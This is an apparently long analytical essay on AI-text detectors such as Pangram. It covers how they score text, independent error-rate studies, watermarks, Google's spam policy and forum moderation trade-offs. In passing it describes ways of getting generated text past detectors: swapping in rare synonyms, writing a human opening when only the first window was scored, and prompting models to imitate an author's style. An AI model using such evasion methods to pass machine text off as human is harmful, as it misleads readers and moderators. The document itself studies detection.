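Karo (2026), in *Does Pangram Work on Substack?*, found that Pangram scored two excerpts from meeting transcripts as 100% AI, though people had spoken the words. The excerpts were only 65 and 52 words long, too short for Substack's scan, and two cases are too few to tell how often this happens. But someone who rewrites a chatbot's argument in their own words may get a score of zero without believing or understanding any of it.

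### Using the score without trusting it on quality

A reader who cares about honesty can still use a detector, as long as she remembers that it analyses wording. Suppose she subscribes to a market analyst and a diarist, and recent posts by both score 90%. She may keep reading the analyst, whose figures she can check, and cancel the diary, because she was paying to hear from a particular person. She can do this without thinking the diary is badly written, just as she wouldn't recommend a dull post because it scored zero.

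She would probably want to read the diarist's "How I make this" statement before cancelling. If she learns that the diarist dictates each entry and a model tidies it up, she may decide this is close enough to what she paid for.

Spero argues both for this position and for filtering. He told CJR that he wants a more honest internet, but he also asked, "If you're not going to bother writing your newsletter, why should I read it?" That question assumes that an author who didn't write the words put too little effort into the piece to make it worth reading. Readers who only want to know who wrote a text don't need that assumption. A label or a scan on request is enough for them, and they have no reason to want a platform to reject the text.

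## The case for judging the text and not its source

Many people care less about who wrote a text than about whether it is worth reading. They think a site should judge a post by whether it is accurate, original and useful, regardless of how it was written. Many of them accept that the best detectors now work well, but they would object even to one that never made a mistake.

Google has put this view into practice on the largest scale, in the rules that decide which web pages its search engine shows.

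### Google's rule on mass-produced pages

Google used to treat text as spam simply because it was automatically generated. As late as April 2022, John Mueller of Google said publicly that text from machine-learning tools broke the company's guidelines, according to *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* (Rijo, 2026). ChatGPT came out that November, and ten weeks later Google (2023) published guidance promising to reward good content "however it is produced" and to treat AI text as spam only when its main purpose was to manipulate search rankings.

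Google defended this by comparing AI text with the articles that human writers had mass-produced about ten years earlier. Nobody had thought it reasonable to ban all human writing in response, so Google had changed its ranking systems to favour better pages. The comparison is a little unfair, because a ban on human writing would have removed almost everything Google had to show, while a ban on machine writing in 2023 would have left most of the web in place. Google also pointed out, more convincingly, that automation had long produced useful text, such as sports scores and weather forecasts.

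In March 2024 Google replaced its old rule on automatically generated content with one against "scaled content abuse". Google defines this as generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users, "no matter how it's created". One of its examples is using AI to produce many pages that add nothing for users. People or older software could do all the others, such as copying a site's pages and swapping in synonyms, or spreading the output over several sites to hide how much there is.

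Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) gives a practical reason for the change: it isn't always clear whether low-quality pages came purely from automation. Madler (2026), in *SlopShape*, a study of AI-written company blogs, goes further and attributes the policy to the failure of detectors on reworded text. That can't be the whole explanation, since Google had stated the principle a year earlier. But the difficulty of detection makes Google's choice weaker evidence for the principle than it first seems, because Google might have made the same choice if it had wanted to remove AI text but couldn't identify it.

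Google enforces the rule partly through SpamBrain, an automated system that demotes sites without notifying their owners. Google's staff can also penalise a site by hand, and the owner then gets a written notice and can appeal. Rijo notes that Google has never published a threshold, such as a number of pages or a rate of publishing, and that volume alone doesn't break the rule.

Google's *Search Quality Evaluator Guidelines* (2025) explains how to judge a page without knowing its origin. The manual is for the people who rate search results so that Google can test its ranking systems. It tells them to give the lowest rating to a site full of valueless mass-produced pages after looking at several of them, even if they can't tell whether an AI made them. One example is an article about praying mantises that drifts into "praying mollies" and "praying mollusks" and claims that there are no poisonous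 snakes. Google thinks software probably wrote the article and nobody edited it, but bases the rating on the errors. It also warns raters that the use of AI alone doesn't determine how much effort went into a page or what rating it deserves.

Origin does matter to Google when a site lies about it. Google tells its raters to give the lowest rating to a site that puts AI-generated articles under invented author profiles to make them look human. It only suggests that honest publishers add some information about how they made automatically generated content.

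A Google guide for website owners advises against publishing anything that "could easily be produced by a generative AI model". It contrasts "commodity" content, such as seven tips for first-time homebuyers, with an account of why one buyer skipped the inspection and what they learned about the sewer line. This standard depends on whether a model could easily have written the text, not on whether one did. Seven obvious tips typed by hand would fail it, while a chatbot's write-up of what a buyer told it about their sewer line would pass.

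In practice a rule that ignores origin can still fall mostly on machine-written text, because a model is the cheapest way to produce thousands of pages. Montti (2026), in *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*, describes reports that a recent update to Google's spam filters mainly caught mass-generated AI pages. In an earlier case, from 2023, the marketer Jake Ward described copying the list of pages on Exceljet, a site of spreadsheet tutorials, and using AI to publish about 1,800 articles on the same topics for a startup called Causal. According to figures that Rijo cites, Causal's traffic then fell from roughly 610,000 visits to 190,000 in about ten weeks. Google's present rule would have covered the scheme equally well if Ward had hired freelancers to write the articles, so catching mostly AI pages need not be a problem for Google.

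A forum can't simply copy Google's approach, because Google judges whole sites, and its raters look at several pages before deciding that a site is worthless. A moderator with one post from a stranger has nothing else by that person to compare it with.

### Gwern's rule

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist and long-standing LessWrong member, proposed an *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy* for forums. It requires people to improve machine-written or machine-edited text before posting it. The only exception is text they present as a sample, for instance to show what a particular model would say about something. Readers can vote on samples as they please.

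Gwern thinks an author who posts a model's answer should first check that the references exist and support its claims, make sure the answer makes sense, and fix any mistakes. Gwern also wants authors who have a model edit a draft to check that the edits improved it. Gwern opposes banning AI as such, and hopes it will make people better writers and thinkers.

Gwern's reason for the rule is that readers could have got an unimproved comment from a chatbot themselves, which is close to Alpert's complaint about expanded prompts. Gwern therefore wants such comments treated like spam, with downvotes and bans.

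The rule should probably allow an answer that someone checked and had no need to change, because Gwern counts filtering, fact-checking and comparing several models' answers as ways of adding value. Read literally, though, it would forbid posting an answer that was already right. Gwern's examples date from the time of GPT-4, when a careful reader could nearly always find something to fix, but with the models of late 2026, someone might check every line and change nothing.

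Gwern's rule, like LessWrong's 2025 policy, is hard to enforce because moderators can't see how much work an author did. But some violations leave evidence. A moderator can look up a reference in a minute, and if the paper doesn't exist, the author didn't check it. Looking up references detects carelessness directly, and it also catches people who invent references themselves.

### The essays of 2026

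After Substack introduced its scan button, most of the dispute was over how often Pangram makes mistakes. Several essayists said this was the wrong thing to argue about. Requarth, in *What a Better AI Detector Doesn't Fix*, accepts that Pangram performs about as well in independent tests as its maker claims, but still thinks adding it to Substack will do more harm than good.

Requarth's main example is Emma Klint, who writes in English as a second language and uses AI for everything she publishes. Klint describes herself as neurodivergent, with strong verbal processing and a poor working memory. Talking through her ideas with a model lets her hold on to thoughts she would otherwise lose halfway through. Requarth sometimes hears echoes of Claude in her posts and dislikes them, but thinks it would be shallow to take that reaction seriously when the posts contain so much thought. Klint's objection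 to Pangram is that "even a perfect score would answer the wrong question". She doesn't claim that it would misjudge her writing.

One of Requarth's readers suggested a gentler option: letting readers choose to see human writing first. Requarth replied that Klint would then struggle to find readers and not know why, while people who churn out half-finished posts would reword them until they passed.

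Klint's case shows that filtering text by its source can hide good work. It can't show how often that would happen, because she is one writer and Requarth picked her as a good example.

Sam Rogers illustrates the general point with an apple in Signals & Subtractions' *Writing Quality After AI*. You can learn its variety from a catalogue, hear from the grower that it is organic, and see its skin in a photograph, but still not know whether it is crisp. Rogers thinks people have slipped into using authorship as a stand-in for quality because it is easier to talk about. The essay is a fair example of how badly the two match, since it took more work than plenty of hand-typed posts. Rogers dictated passages, had one model do research, had another rewrite the whole draft at one and a half times the length, cut and reordered it by hand, and had a model trim about a fifth of the result.

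*Slop detection, not AI detection* applies this to editing. It points out that a well-argued draft can sound like a model and an empty one can sound like a person. Its author built a free tool that examines style and substance separately. Suppose a draft includes the claim that a new review process has dramatically improved a team's work. An editor can ask what changed and how anyone measured the improvement, then use the answer to decide whether to keep the claim, without knowing who wrote it.

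An obvious reply to Rogers's apple example is that shoppers choose apples by variety, because they can't taste each one first and variety is a decent guide to taste.

### When the source stops mattering

The central argument for judging the text itself is that its source is useful evidence of quality only until you can test the text directly. Suppose your radiator is cold at the top and you find two sets of instructions for fixing it, one by a plumber and one by a chatbot. Before trying either, you have reason to prefer the plumber's. But if you follow the chatbot's and the radiator warms up, you know the instructions work, and finding out afterwards who wrote them shouldn't change your judgment of them.

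On this view, a text's source is useful only as a clue to its quality, so the better a reader can assess the text itself, the less the source adds.

Knowing the source of a post helps less when the reader judges the text carefully. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 40% of a forum's human-written posts are worth reading, compared with 10% of its machine-written ones. A reader skims each post and keeps 90% of the good posts and 20% of the poor ones. Of the posts she keeps, 75% of the human-written ones are good, compared with 33% of the machine-written ones, so knowing the source would still help her a great deal. If she instead reads each post closely and misjudges only 1% of the good posts and 1% of the poor ones, those figures rise to about 99% and 92%, and the source hardly matters.

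The argument for judging the text and not its source is strong for short texts, code that a reader can run, and proofs that a computer can check. It is weaker for a long essay on an unfamiliar subject, where even a careful reader may not notice what is wrong.

Judging the text alone fails altogether when its value depends on who wrote it. A reader can't tell from a review complaining of cold soup whether the reviewer ever ate at the restaurant. The TsviBT argument about testimony is mostly about this kind of text, and the point about radiators doesn't weaken it. Rogers similarly accepts that readers may value an account partly because a particular person wrote it.

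Where readers can judge a text for themselves, another reason to hide its source is that knowing it can spoil their judgement. A friend of Rogers gave ChatGPT and Claude a real Monet, told each that an AI had made it, and asked how close it came to the real thing. Both called it soulless. Rogers, who had proposed using models to help assess writing, admits to having no clean answer to this. People may be just as easily swayed by knowing the source. Requarth reports that Marc Watkins, who teaches writing at the University of Mississippi, spent a week with Pangram's labels on every post in several social feeds. Watkins stopped reading and interacting with the posts and looked at the labels instead. This is one person's experience over one week, but if many readers behave the same way, labels will lead people to assess less of what they see.

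### What a perfect filter would gain

How much an origin filter helps or hurts depends on a few quantities, and their combined effect is easiest to see with a detector that never errs. Suppose a forum receives 1,000 posts in a month, 400 of them written by a machine. As before, 10% of the machine-written posts and 40% of the human-written ones are worth reading.

| | Posts | Worth reading | Poor | Share worth reading |
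|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 600 | 240 | 360 | 40% |
| Machine-written | 400 | 40 | 360 | 10% |
| All posts | 1,000 | 280 | 720 | 28% |

A flawless detector that removes every machine-written post from the forum raises the share of posts worth reading from 28% to 40%, so most of what remains is still not worth reading. It also removes 40 of the 280 good posts and leaves 360 of the 720 poor posts, because people wrote them.

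Now suppose 40% of the machine-written posts are also good and the other numbers stay the same. The forum then has 400 good posts, 240 by people and 160 by machines. The filter removes the 160, so the forum loses two fifths of its good posts, while the share worth reading stays at 40%.

The general rule takes one line of algebra. The base rate is the share of posts in the pool that a machine wrote; call it *b*. Let *h* be the share of human-written posts worth reading, and *m* the share of machine-written ones. Before filtering, the share of all posts worth reading is (1 − *b*) × *h* + *b* × *m*. After a perfect filter it is *h*. Subtracting the one from the other gives

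gain = *b* × (*h* − *m*)

or the base rate times the gap between the two rates. In the first example that is 0.4 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.12, which is the rise from 28% to 40%.

Even a perfect filter can't raise the forum above the level of its human writers, so if *h* is low the forum will stay poor. A high base rate of machine-written posts increases both the improvement from filtering and the number of good posts lost. If machines wrote 900 of the 1,000 posts, the filter would raise the share worth reading from 13% to 40%, but it would discard 90 of the 130 good posts. If the machine-written posts were more often worth reading than the human ones, the filter would lower that share.

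These rates are invented to show how the quantities combine and are not estimates for any real forum. A good detector can measure the base rate. The gap is much harder to measure, because somebody has to judge a sample of posts without knowing who wrote them. It will also change as models improve and authors respond to the filter.

### Newcomers and established users

The gap also varies between groups of authors. Established users have a reputation to lose, and they became established because readers liked their earlier posts. There is more reason to expect that some thought went into a machine-written post from one of them than into one from an account created that morning.

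To see how this affects the totals, suppose newcomers and established users each wrote 500 of the same 1,000 posts. Machines wrote 300 of the newcomers' posts, and 2% of those are good. People wrote the other 200, and 30% of those are good. Machines wrote 100 of the established users' posts, and 34% of those are good. People wrote the other 400, and 45% of those are good. The totals match the table above.

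| A perfect filter applied to | Posts removed | Good posts lost | Share of that group's posts worth reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 300 | 6 | 13% before, 30% after |
| Established users | 100 | 34 | 43% before, 45% after |

A forum that filtered only newcomers would get nearly all the benefit of filtering everybody and avoid nearly all the harm, which comes from filtering established users. It would end up with 39% of its posts worth reading, compared with 40% if it filtered everybody, and it would lose six good posts instead of 40.

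LessWrong drew a line of this kind in 2025 and dropped it in 2026. Dropping it would have been a mistake if the only aim were to raise the share of good posts and the real rates were close to these. But the moderators' main reason was that a post should be its author's testimony, and the formula has no bearing on that.

Filtering only newcomers has a drawback that the table doesn't show. The six authors who lose a good post are people nobody knows yet, and they may leave the forum after a rejection, whereas an established user would write to a moderator.

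### When nobody can assess everything

Moderators can accept nearly all of this and still want the filter, replying that they would gladly judge every post on its merits but have too many to read. According to an essay from the Stanford Humanities Center, even a perfect detector probably wouldn't tell us "what we care to know", but producing text now takes less effort than reading it. The radiator argument shows that the source doesn't matter once you have assessed a text, but a moderator with a queue must first decide which texts to assess.

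Suppose the volunteers at the forum with 1,000 posts have 50 hours a month between them and take five minutes to assess each post, which is quick for anything long. They can assess 600 posts. If they take posts in random order, they will find about 168 good ones. If a detector lets them take the human-written posts first, they will find 240. Finding the 40 good machine-written posts still in the queue would take another 33 hours, or about 50 minutes for each good post, compared with under 13 minutes for each good human-written one.

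For people in this position, the 40 discarded posts are a smaller loss than they seem, because the volunteers would have missed more good posts without the detector. Google avoids the problem because automated systems do most of its assessing. Gwern's rule moves the work to authors, so it helps only if they do it.

The reply is a reason to use the score to decide what to read first, and a weaker reason to reject a post outright. If the score only sets the reading order, Klint's post goes to the back of the queue, where a volunteer with a spare hour or a reader who already knows her work can still find it. Like the filter, the reply also depends on the gap in quality between human-written and machine-written posts. If 40% of the machine-written posts were good too, the volunteers would find 240 good posts in their 50 hours whatever order they read in, and they would have no reason to look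 at the score.

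## What a detector's score measures

Moderators who sort a queue by AI score need to know what the score measures. Detectors calculate it in different ways, and their methods explain why early detectors flagged so many human writers and why the best current ones still can't distinguish a careful post from a careless one.

### Predictability

A language model writes by estimating how likely each possible next word is and then choosing among the likely ones. *How does Pangram work?* (Aerts, 2026) gives the example "I'm going to take my dog for a ...", where a model would rate "walk" and "run" as likely and "harbinger" as very unlikely. Early detectors ran a finished text through a language model and measured how likely each word was according to the model. The more often a text used likely words, the more likely the detector was to class it as machine-written.

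The usual measure is perplexity. If a model gives the *n* words of a passage the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

and a low value means that the words were easy to predict. Four words with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 have a perplexity of about 2.8. If the author replaces the last one with a rare synonym whose probability is 0.001, the perplexity rises to about 8.9. A few rare synonyms were therefore enough to get generated text past such a detector.

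These detectors also often wrongly flagged plain human writing, such as lab reports and thank-you letters, because it is predictable whoever writes it. They did even worse on famous texts. They classed the Declaration of Independence as AI-generated because it appears thousands of times in language models' training data, which makes every word of it easy to predict.

The method also works poorly on recent models. *LLMTrace* (Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of human and machine texts in English and Russian and uses it to test three detectors based on predictability. It reports F1 scores, which combine the share of machine texts that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are right. A perfect detector scores 1. Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.69, and Binoculars scored 0.02 on Russian texts with settings meant for English. A classifier trained on examples from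 the same collection scored 0.99. Training on similar texts gave it an advantage, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

### Trained classifiers

Modern detectors such as Pangram learn the difference between human and AI writing from examples. The developer starts with documents that people wrote. For each one, a language model generates a counterpart on the same subject, with the same length and tone. Pangram calls this a synthetic mirror. The classifier then trains on the pairs. Pangram started with about a million human documents, according to *How does Pangram actually detect AI?*, JunkMan's summary of a podcast interview with Spero.

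The pairing matters because a classifier will use any difference that separates the two groups. If the human examples were mostly recipes and the machine ones mostly legal summaries, it could do well by topic alone. Pairing each human review of a toaster with a machine review of the same toaster leaves little difference except how they are written.

Aerts writes that this alone easily gets a classifier to 98% accuracy, which is still one mistake in every 50 documents. To improve on that, the developer runs the classifier over many more human documents, collects the ones it gets wrong, generates counterparts for them, and retrains it on the larger set. The *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) calls this hard negative mining and credits it, together with the mirrors, for the classifier's accuracy. According to JunkMan, Pangram rebuilds its detector every three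 to six weeks to keep up with new language models.

In *Seeing in Pangram Space*, Masrour, Thai and Emi (2026) explain that the detector they studied is a language model retrained to classify text, and that it uses neither perplexity nor a hand-made list of telltale phrases. To find out what it had learned, they trained simple classifiers on the numbers that pass between its layers, the successive stages of its computation. After the second layer, a simple classifier could separate human from machine text with 83% accuracy. By layer 24 it made no mistakes, though the test set was only about 100 texts.

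In these numbers, the machine texts also grouped by the company whose model wrote them, though the detector hadn't been trained to tell companies apart. A simple classifier using the numbers picked the right model family out of six 91% of the time. The detector's maker ran these experiments on its own product, but the results fit Aerts's description of detection as "a problem of author identification", in which some of the authors are machines.

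### From windows to a document score

A detector usually cuts a long document into short passages, or windows, and estimates the probability that a machine wrote each one. It labels a window machine-written if the estimate is above a cut-off. The document's AI score is the share of windows with that label.

Suppose someone submits a 1,000-word post and a simple detector cuts it into ten windows of 100 words.

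| Windows | Estimated probability that a machine wrote each | Result with a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 0.97 | Machine |
| 7 | 0.62 | Machine |
| 8 | 0.45 | Human |
| 9 and 10 | 0.03 | Human |

Seven of the ten windows count as AI-written, so the post scores 70%. The detector is close to certain about eight of the ten windows, so the 70% doesn't measure its confidence. The score also depends on a cut-off that readers never see. The same post would score 80% with a cut-off of 0.4 and 60% with a cut-off of 0.7.

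Suppose the author had generated the whole post and then written one 20-word sentence by hand in every window. Each window would still be 80% machine-written and would probably stay above the cut-off, so the post would score 100% even though a person wrote 200 of its 1,000 words. Pangram warned that version 3.1 of its detector was accurate to a resolution of about 75 words, so it could class shorter human passages inside AI text as AI. Short machine-written passages in a mostly human text could presumably go unnoticed in the same way.

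A detector's score also depends on how the program divides a document. An older version of Pangram's service scored only the first window of a text, so an introduction written by a person could have made a generated article pass as human. In May 2026, Pangram changed how its detector divides documents of more than 450 words but kept the same underlying model (Pangram, 2026). The same long post could therefore have received different scores before and after the change.

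deBoer complains that people take "100% AI" to mean that the detector is 100% sure. Pangram reports its confidence separately and, in his experience, shows it only when that confidence is high.

Pangram 4, released in 2026, works with longer windows, of up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words), and also labels every token as human, AI-assisted or AI-generated, according to eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*. That should make it better at finding a human sentence inside a generated paragraph. But it also reports a number for each passage that is easy to misread. eesel AI's *Pangram 4* quotes the formula from Pangram's documentation:

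AI assistance score = P(AI-generated) + 0.5 × P(AI-assisted)

Suppose a detector gives one passage a 62% probability of being AI-generated and a 38% probability of being human-written. It gives another passage 30% for AI-generated, 64% for AI-assisted and 6% for human-written. If the detector's score counts AI-assisted text as half AI-generated, both passages score 0.62, but the first is probably a chatbot's work and the second is probably a person's draft that a model edited.

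### Grading the amount of editing

Cutting a text into windows works best when a person wrote some paragraphs and a model wrote others. It works less well when a person writes a paragraph and asks a model to improve it, because then both shaped every sentence. This is a common way to use AI. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study which found that about two thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT ask it to change a text the user supplies.

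EditLens, which Pangram built into its detector, estimates how much a model changed a text. The researchers took human documents from before 2022 and had three language models edit them, using 303 different instructions such as "Make this more descriptive". They then measured how far each edit had moved the text from the original. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, produced one list for the original (*u*) and one for the edited version (*v*), and the distance between them was

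distance = 1 − (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| × |*v*|)

An unchanged text has a distance of 0. The researchers trained a detector to predict the distance from the edited version alone, since a teacher or moderator rarely has the original draft.

As a check on the measure, three people who read a lot of AI text judged which of two edited versions contained more AI editing. Their judgments agreed moderately well with the measure, at 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The scores also move in the expected direction. They rise when a model repeatedly edits the same human text, and they fall by 0.33 on average when an expert edits a model's text by hand. They hardly change when a model edits text that a model wrote.

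Emi describes five levels, from fully human through light, medium and heavy editing to fully AI-generated. The version that Pangram (2025) released that December has four, without the heavy one. The company gives an example in which ChatGPT edited a person's paragraph about the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro in three ways:

| Instruction to ChatGPT | Score | Pangram's label |
|---|---|---|
| Clean it up for a literary journal | 0.52 | Lightly edited |
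| Make the language more vibrant | 0.79 | Moderately edited |
| Rewrite it in the style of Ishiguro | 0.89 | Fully AI |

Pangram labels a score of 0.52 a light edit, even though the number might suggest that a machine did half the work. It labels the last version "fully AI" although the argument about Ishiguro came from a person, so the label doesn't mean that the author contributed nothing.

The levels have no natural boundaries, and Pangram calls placing them "more of an art than a science", The Decoder reports. When version 3.0 came out, the free service showed only two categories, labeling light assistance as human and moderate assistance as AI-generated. Nearly identical drafts on either side of that boundary would have received opposite labels.

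A single number also can't show where the editing happened. *MixDetect* (2026) estimates how much of a text a model edited and how heavily it edited those parts, then multiplies the two to get the overall amount of editing. Half an essay rewritten at an intensity of 0.8 gives 0.4, the same as a whole essay edited more lightly at an intensity of 0.4. An author who generated the conclusion could therefore get the same score as one who had a model smooth every sentence.

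Researchers disagree on what should count as AI-written. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared Pangram with general-purpose chatbots on 24 collections of test documents. The paper's labels treat any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, including one set in which the model typically changed 2% of the words. Pangram applies the label "AI-assisted" only above a certain amount of editing, so Desai and colleagues, one of whom is Pangram's co-founder Emi, left Pangram's results on such texts out of the comparison.

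Translations are even harder to judge, because a model chooses the words but the ideas can be a person's. After Pangram published its scores for the ICLR reviews, a reviewer who had written in Chinese and used ChatGPT to translate the reviews into English found two classed as moderately edited, two as heavily edited and one as lightly edited. The scores are not wrong about the wording, since ChatGPT chose every English word, but the judgements were the reviewer's, who wrote, "i think i am a responsible Reviewer". *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that the documentation for Pangram 4.1 lists AI translations as outside what the detector is meant to handle.

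### Watermarks

A watermark lets the company that runs a model check whether the model produced a text, without relying on the text's style. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it was adding a watermark to Claude's writing to comply with a European Union rule that AI providers must mark the text their models generate. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a method that Google DeepMind published two years earlier.

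At many points in a text, several words would work equally well. For example, either "grey" or "overcast" could follow "The weather today was cold and". A model normally uses a random number to choose between them. With the watermark, it uses a secret key and the few preceding words instead. The choices still look random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check whether a text matches the choices the key would produce.

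Suppose, as a simplification, that a text has 100 points at which Claude had two equally good words to choose from and the key picked one. In a text by anyone else, about 50 of the words would match the key by chance, give or take five. In an unedited text by Claude, all 100 would match. If the author replaced half of the words without knowing the key, about 75 would still match, which would almost never happen by chance. Watermarks work badly on short texts because there are fewer of these points. With only ten, replacing half of the words would leave seven or eight matches, and about one human text in 18 would have eight or more by chance.

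Watermarks also work badly on factual passages and computer code, where often only one word is correct, and on proofread text, where nearly all the words are the person's. But Claude's translations carry the watermark, because Claude chooses every word. Anthropic concedes that the watermark cannot show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. A text without the watermark may still come from another company's model.

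A watermark check is less likely than a detector to flag a person who happens to write like Claude, because that person's text is very unlikely to match the key. All the current Claude models carried the watermark by December 2026, but few moderators can check for it yet. According to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic gives access to the checking tool only to regulators, fact-checkers, researchers and some other organisations.

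### What the score responds to

Without a key, a detector has to rely on style, which works because chatbots have a recognisable one. Companies train them to give clear, helpful answers, and Aerts argues that the resulting preferences are hard to suppress afterwards. Spero, quoted by JunkMan, says a person's writing varies from one sentence to the next, while models "tend to make the same choices over and over". Further training on a single author's work should weaken these habits.

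*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) finds that a model's style is consistent when it writes a text but not when it only edits one. Some words are still much more common in AI-edited text than in human writing. "Notably" is 27 times as frequent, and "consequently" about 21 times.

Different models have surprisingly similar writing styles. Tolstykh and colleagues trained a detector without text from any of one developer's models, then tested it on text from those models. They did this for three developers, and the F1 score never changed by more than about one percentage point, rising slightly in one case.

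Writing style doesn't reliably show what a person did before they started writing or how long they spent on it. Desai and colleagues show this most directly for ideas, because they treat the source of a text's ideas separately from the source of its wording. Some of their test documents are stories that people wrote in their own words from a plot supplied by a model. Pangram 4.1 classed 96% of these as human, which is correct for the wording, but it would be wrong to infer from any of these results that a person had thought up the story.

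Other programs can classify text by where its ideas came from. IdeaLens, a detector built for the purpose, was correct about 87% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was correct on 97% of a smaller sample. These results would help a reader who wants to know whose thinking a text contains, but they wouldn't show whether the thinking was any good.

It is just as hard to tell from the wording whether a text is true. Correcting the date of a battle changes one number and leaves the style the same. Desai and colleagues ran a similar test on chatbots used as detectors. They replaced every year in 190 documents with 2026, which must have made many of them nonsensical, yet three leading models each changed at most four of their 190 verdicts on who wrote the words. That is a strength for detecting machine wording, but a moderator looking for false claims needs another method. Pangram's 2024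 report recommends checking a text's sources independently, since people write misleading text too.

### Better models and higher scores

Tolstykh and colleagues found a weak tendency for text from better models to be easier to detect, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a high detector score meant poor writing. They tested how well two detectors could find passages written by each of 23 models inside mixed texts. As a rough measure of each model's quality, they used its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. For every 100 points of Arena rating, the F1 score rose by 0.08 for one detector and 0.10 for the other. The first result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, and the second met it comfortably.

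Tolstykh and colleagues raise two possible explanations. One is that polished AI text has a more distinctive style. The other is that the highest-rated models also supplied most of the detectors' training examples, so the detectors were best at recognizing their writing. The researchers don't claim that quality itself makes text easier to detect.

Either explanation is a problem for anyone who treats the score as a measure of quality. The detectors did worst on small, mostly older models, with F1 scores below 0.5, compared with more than 0.8 on the leading commercial models. The small models contributed only 32 texts, so the exact figures are unreliable. But if the pattern holds, a forum that rejected high-scoring posts would catch text from the best models more reliably than text from the worst. A high score would not be a sign of good writing either, because the study compared models only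 with one another, and the ratings were of the models in general, not of the passages the detectors flagged.

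## How often detectors are wrong, and who pays for it

Detectors make mistakes even on the narrow question of who worded a text. A false positive hurts the author, and a false negative wastes the time of readers who wanted to avoid machine-written text. The company that made the detector loses little from any single mistake, which is a good reason to look at independent tests before the company's own.

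### The Chicago study

Much of Pangram's reputation rests on a University of Chicago study by Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. (Imas is the economist who argued against machine-written peer reviews.) They collected 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, from product reviews of about 80 words to novel excerpts of nearly 1,000. Four leading models of mid-2025 then wrote a counterpart to each passage. Jabarian and Imas ran everything through three commercial detectors and RoBERTa, a free one that OpenAI had trained on the output of its old GPT-2 model. With every threshold at 0.5, the results were:

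| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Machine passages missed, depending on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

RoBERTa missed little only because it flagged almost everything.

Jabarian and Imas also found the threshold that best separated human from machine text for each detector and each kind of writing. At these thresholds, Pangram's error rates were 2% or below in every case. But Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds using the same passages they tested, and Pangram's best threshold ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1 for novels. A forum would not know the best thresholds in advance, so the results at a fixed threshold are a better guide to the error rates it would see.

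Texts under 50 words, which include many comments and product reviews, are harder to classify. On about 160 human passages of this length, Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5%, depending on the kind of text. It also missed 22% of the short news passages written by Claude Opus 4, though that group seems to have contained only nine passages.

To compare detectors fairly, Jabarian and Imas propose a policy cap, the highest false positive rate a decision-maker will accept. They adjust each detector's threshold until it meets the cap, then compare how much machine text each one catches. This avoids comparing raw scores, since a 0.7 from one program may mean something quite different from a 0.7 from another.

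With false positives capped at 1%, Pangram missed at most 0.3% of any model's passages, GPTZero up to 2.9%, and Originality.ai up to 14%. With a cap of 0.5%, Pangram's results hardly changed, but GPTZero missed every AI passage. It had scored about 14 human passages so high that no threshold up to 0.9 would clear them, so it could meet the cap only by flagging nothing.

The strictest cap was 0.01%, or one in 10,000, which is the rate Pangram advertises. The study is good evidence that Pangram's false positive rate is far below 1%, but its sample of 1,992 passages is too small to confirm a rate of one in 10,000. A single mistake in 1,992 is a rate of 0.05%, which is what Jabarian and Imas recorded for Pangram under this cap. Even a perfect result wouldn't confirm the advertised rate, because a detector that wrongly flags 0.15% of human texts would make no mistakes in a sample this size about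 one time in 20.

### Tests on newer models

Epoch AI, a research group, repeated the exercise in June 2026 with newer models. It used 495 passages of about 500 words, written before 2022 by 99 authors and split evenly between blogs, fiction and scientific writing. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them as AI-written. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. All three caught at least 99% of the text that models wrote from a simple prompt. They did worse when Epoch AI showed a model five passages by an author and asked for something in the same style. Pangram then missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%, and each missed about a quarter or more of the imitations of scientific writing.

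*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) describes a smaller check, in which Pangram and GPTZero cleared all 200 human texts from a public test collection.

In the largest outside test of false positives, Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 and a free detector on 20,100 web pages from a period before they expected any machine text. Pangram 4 flagged two, or about one in 10,000. That is more than twice the rate Pangram claims for this version, but two errors are too few to show that the claim is wrong. The free detector, which they used to estimate how much text on the web is AI-written, flagged 1,593, or about 8%. Someone who has read that "detectors now work" and picks a free one could therefore wrongly flag about one human page in 12. Pangram 4 caught only 71% of machine-written test texts in languages other than English.

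Mathematics is another weak spot. *SnapJudge* (2026), which presents a rival detector for scientific writing, sets Pangram 4's threshold so that it wrongly flags 0.1% of human texts. At that setting, Pangram 4 caught 87% of the prose by leading models but only 66% of their proofs. It did much better on proofs when it received their typesetting source code.

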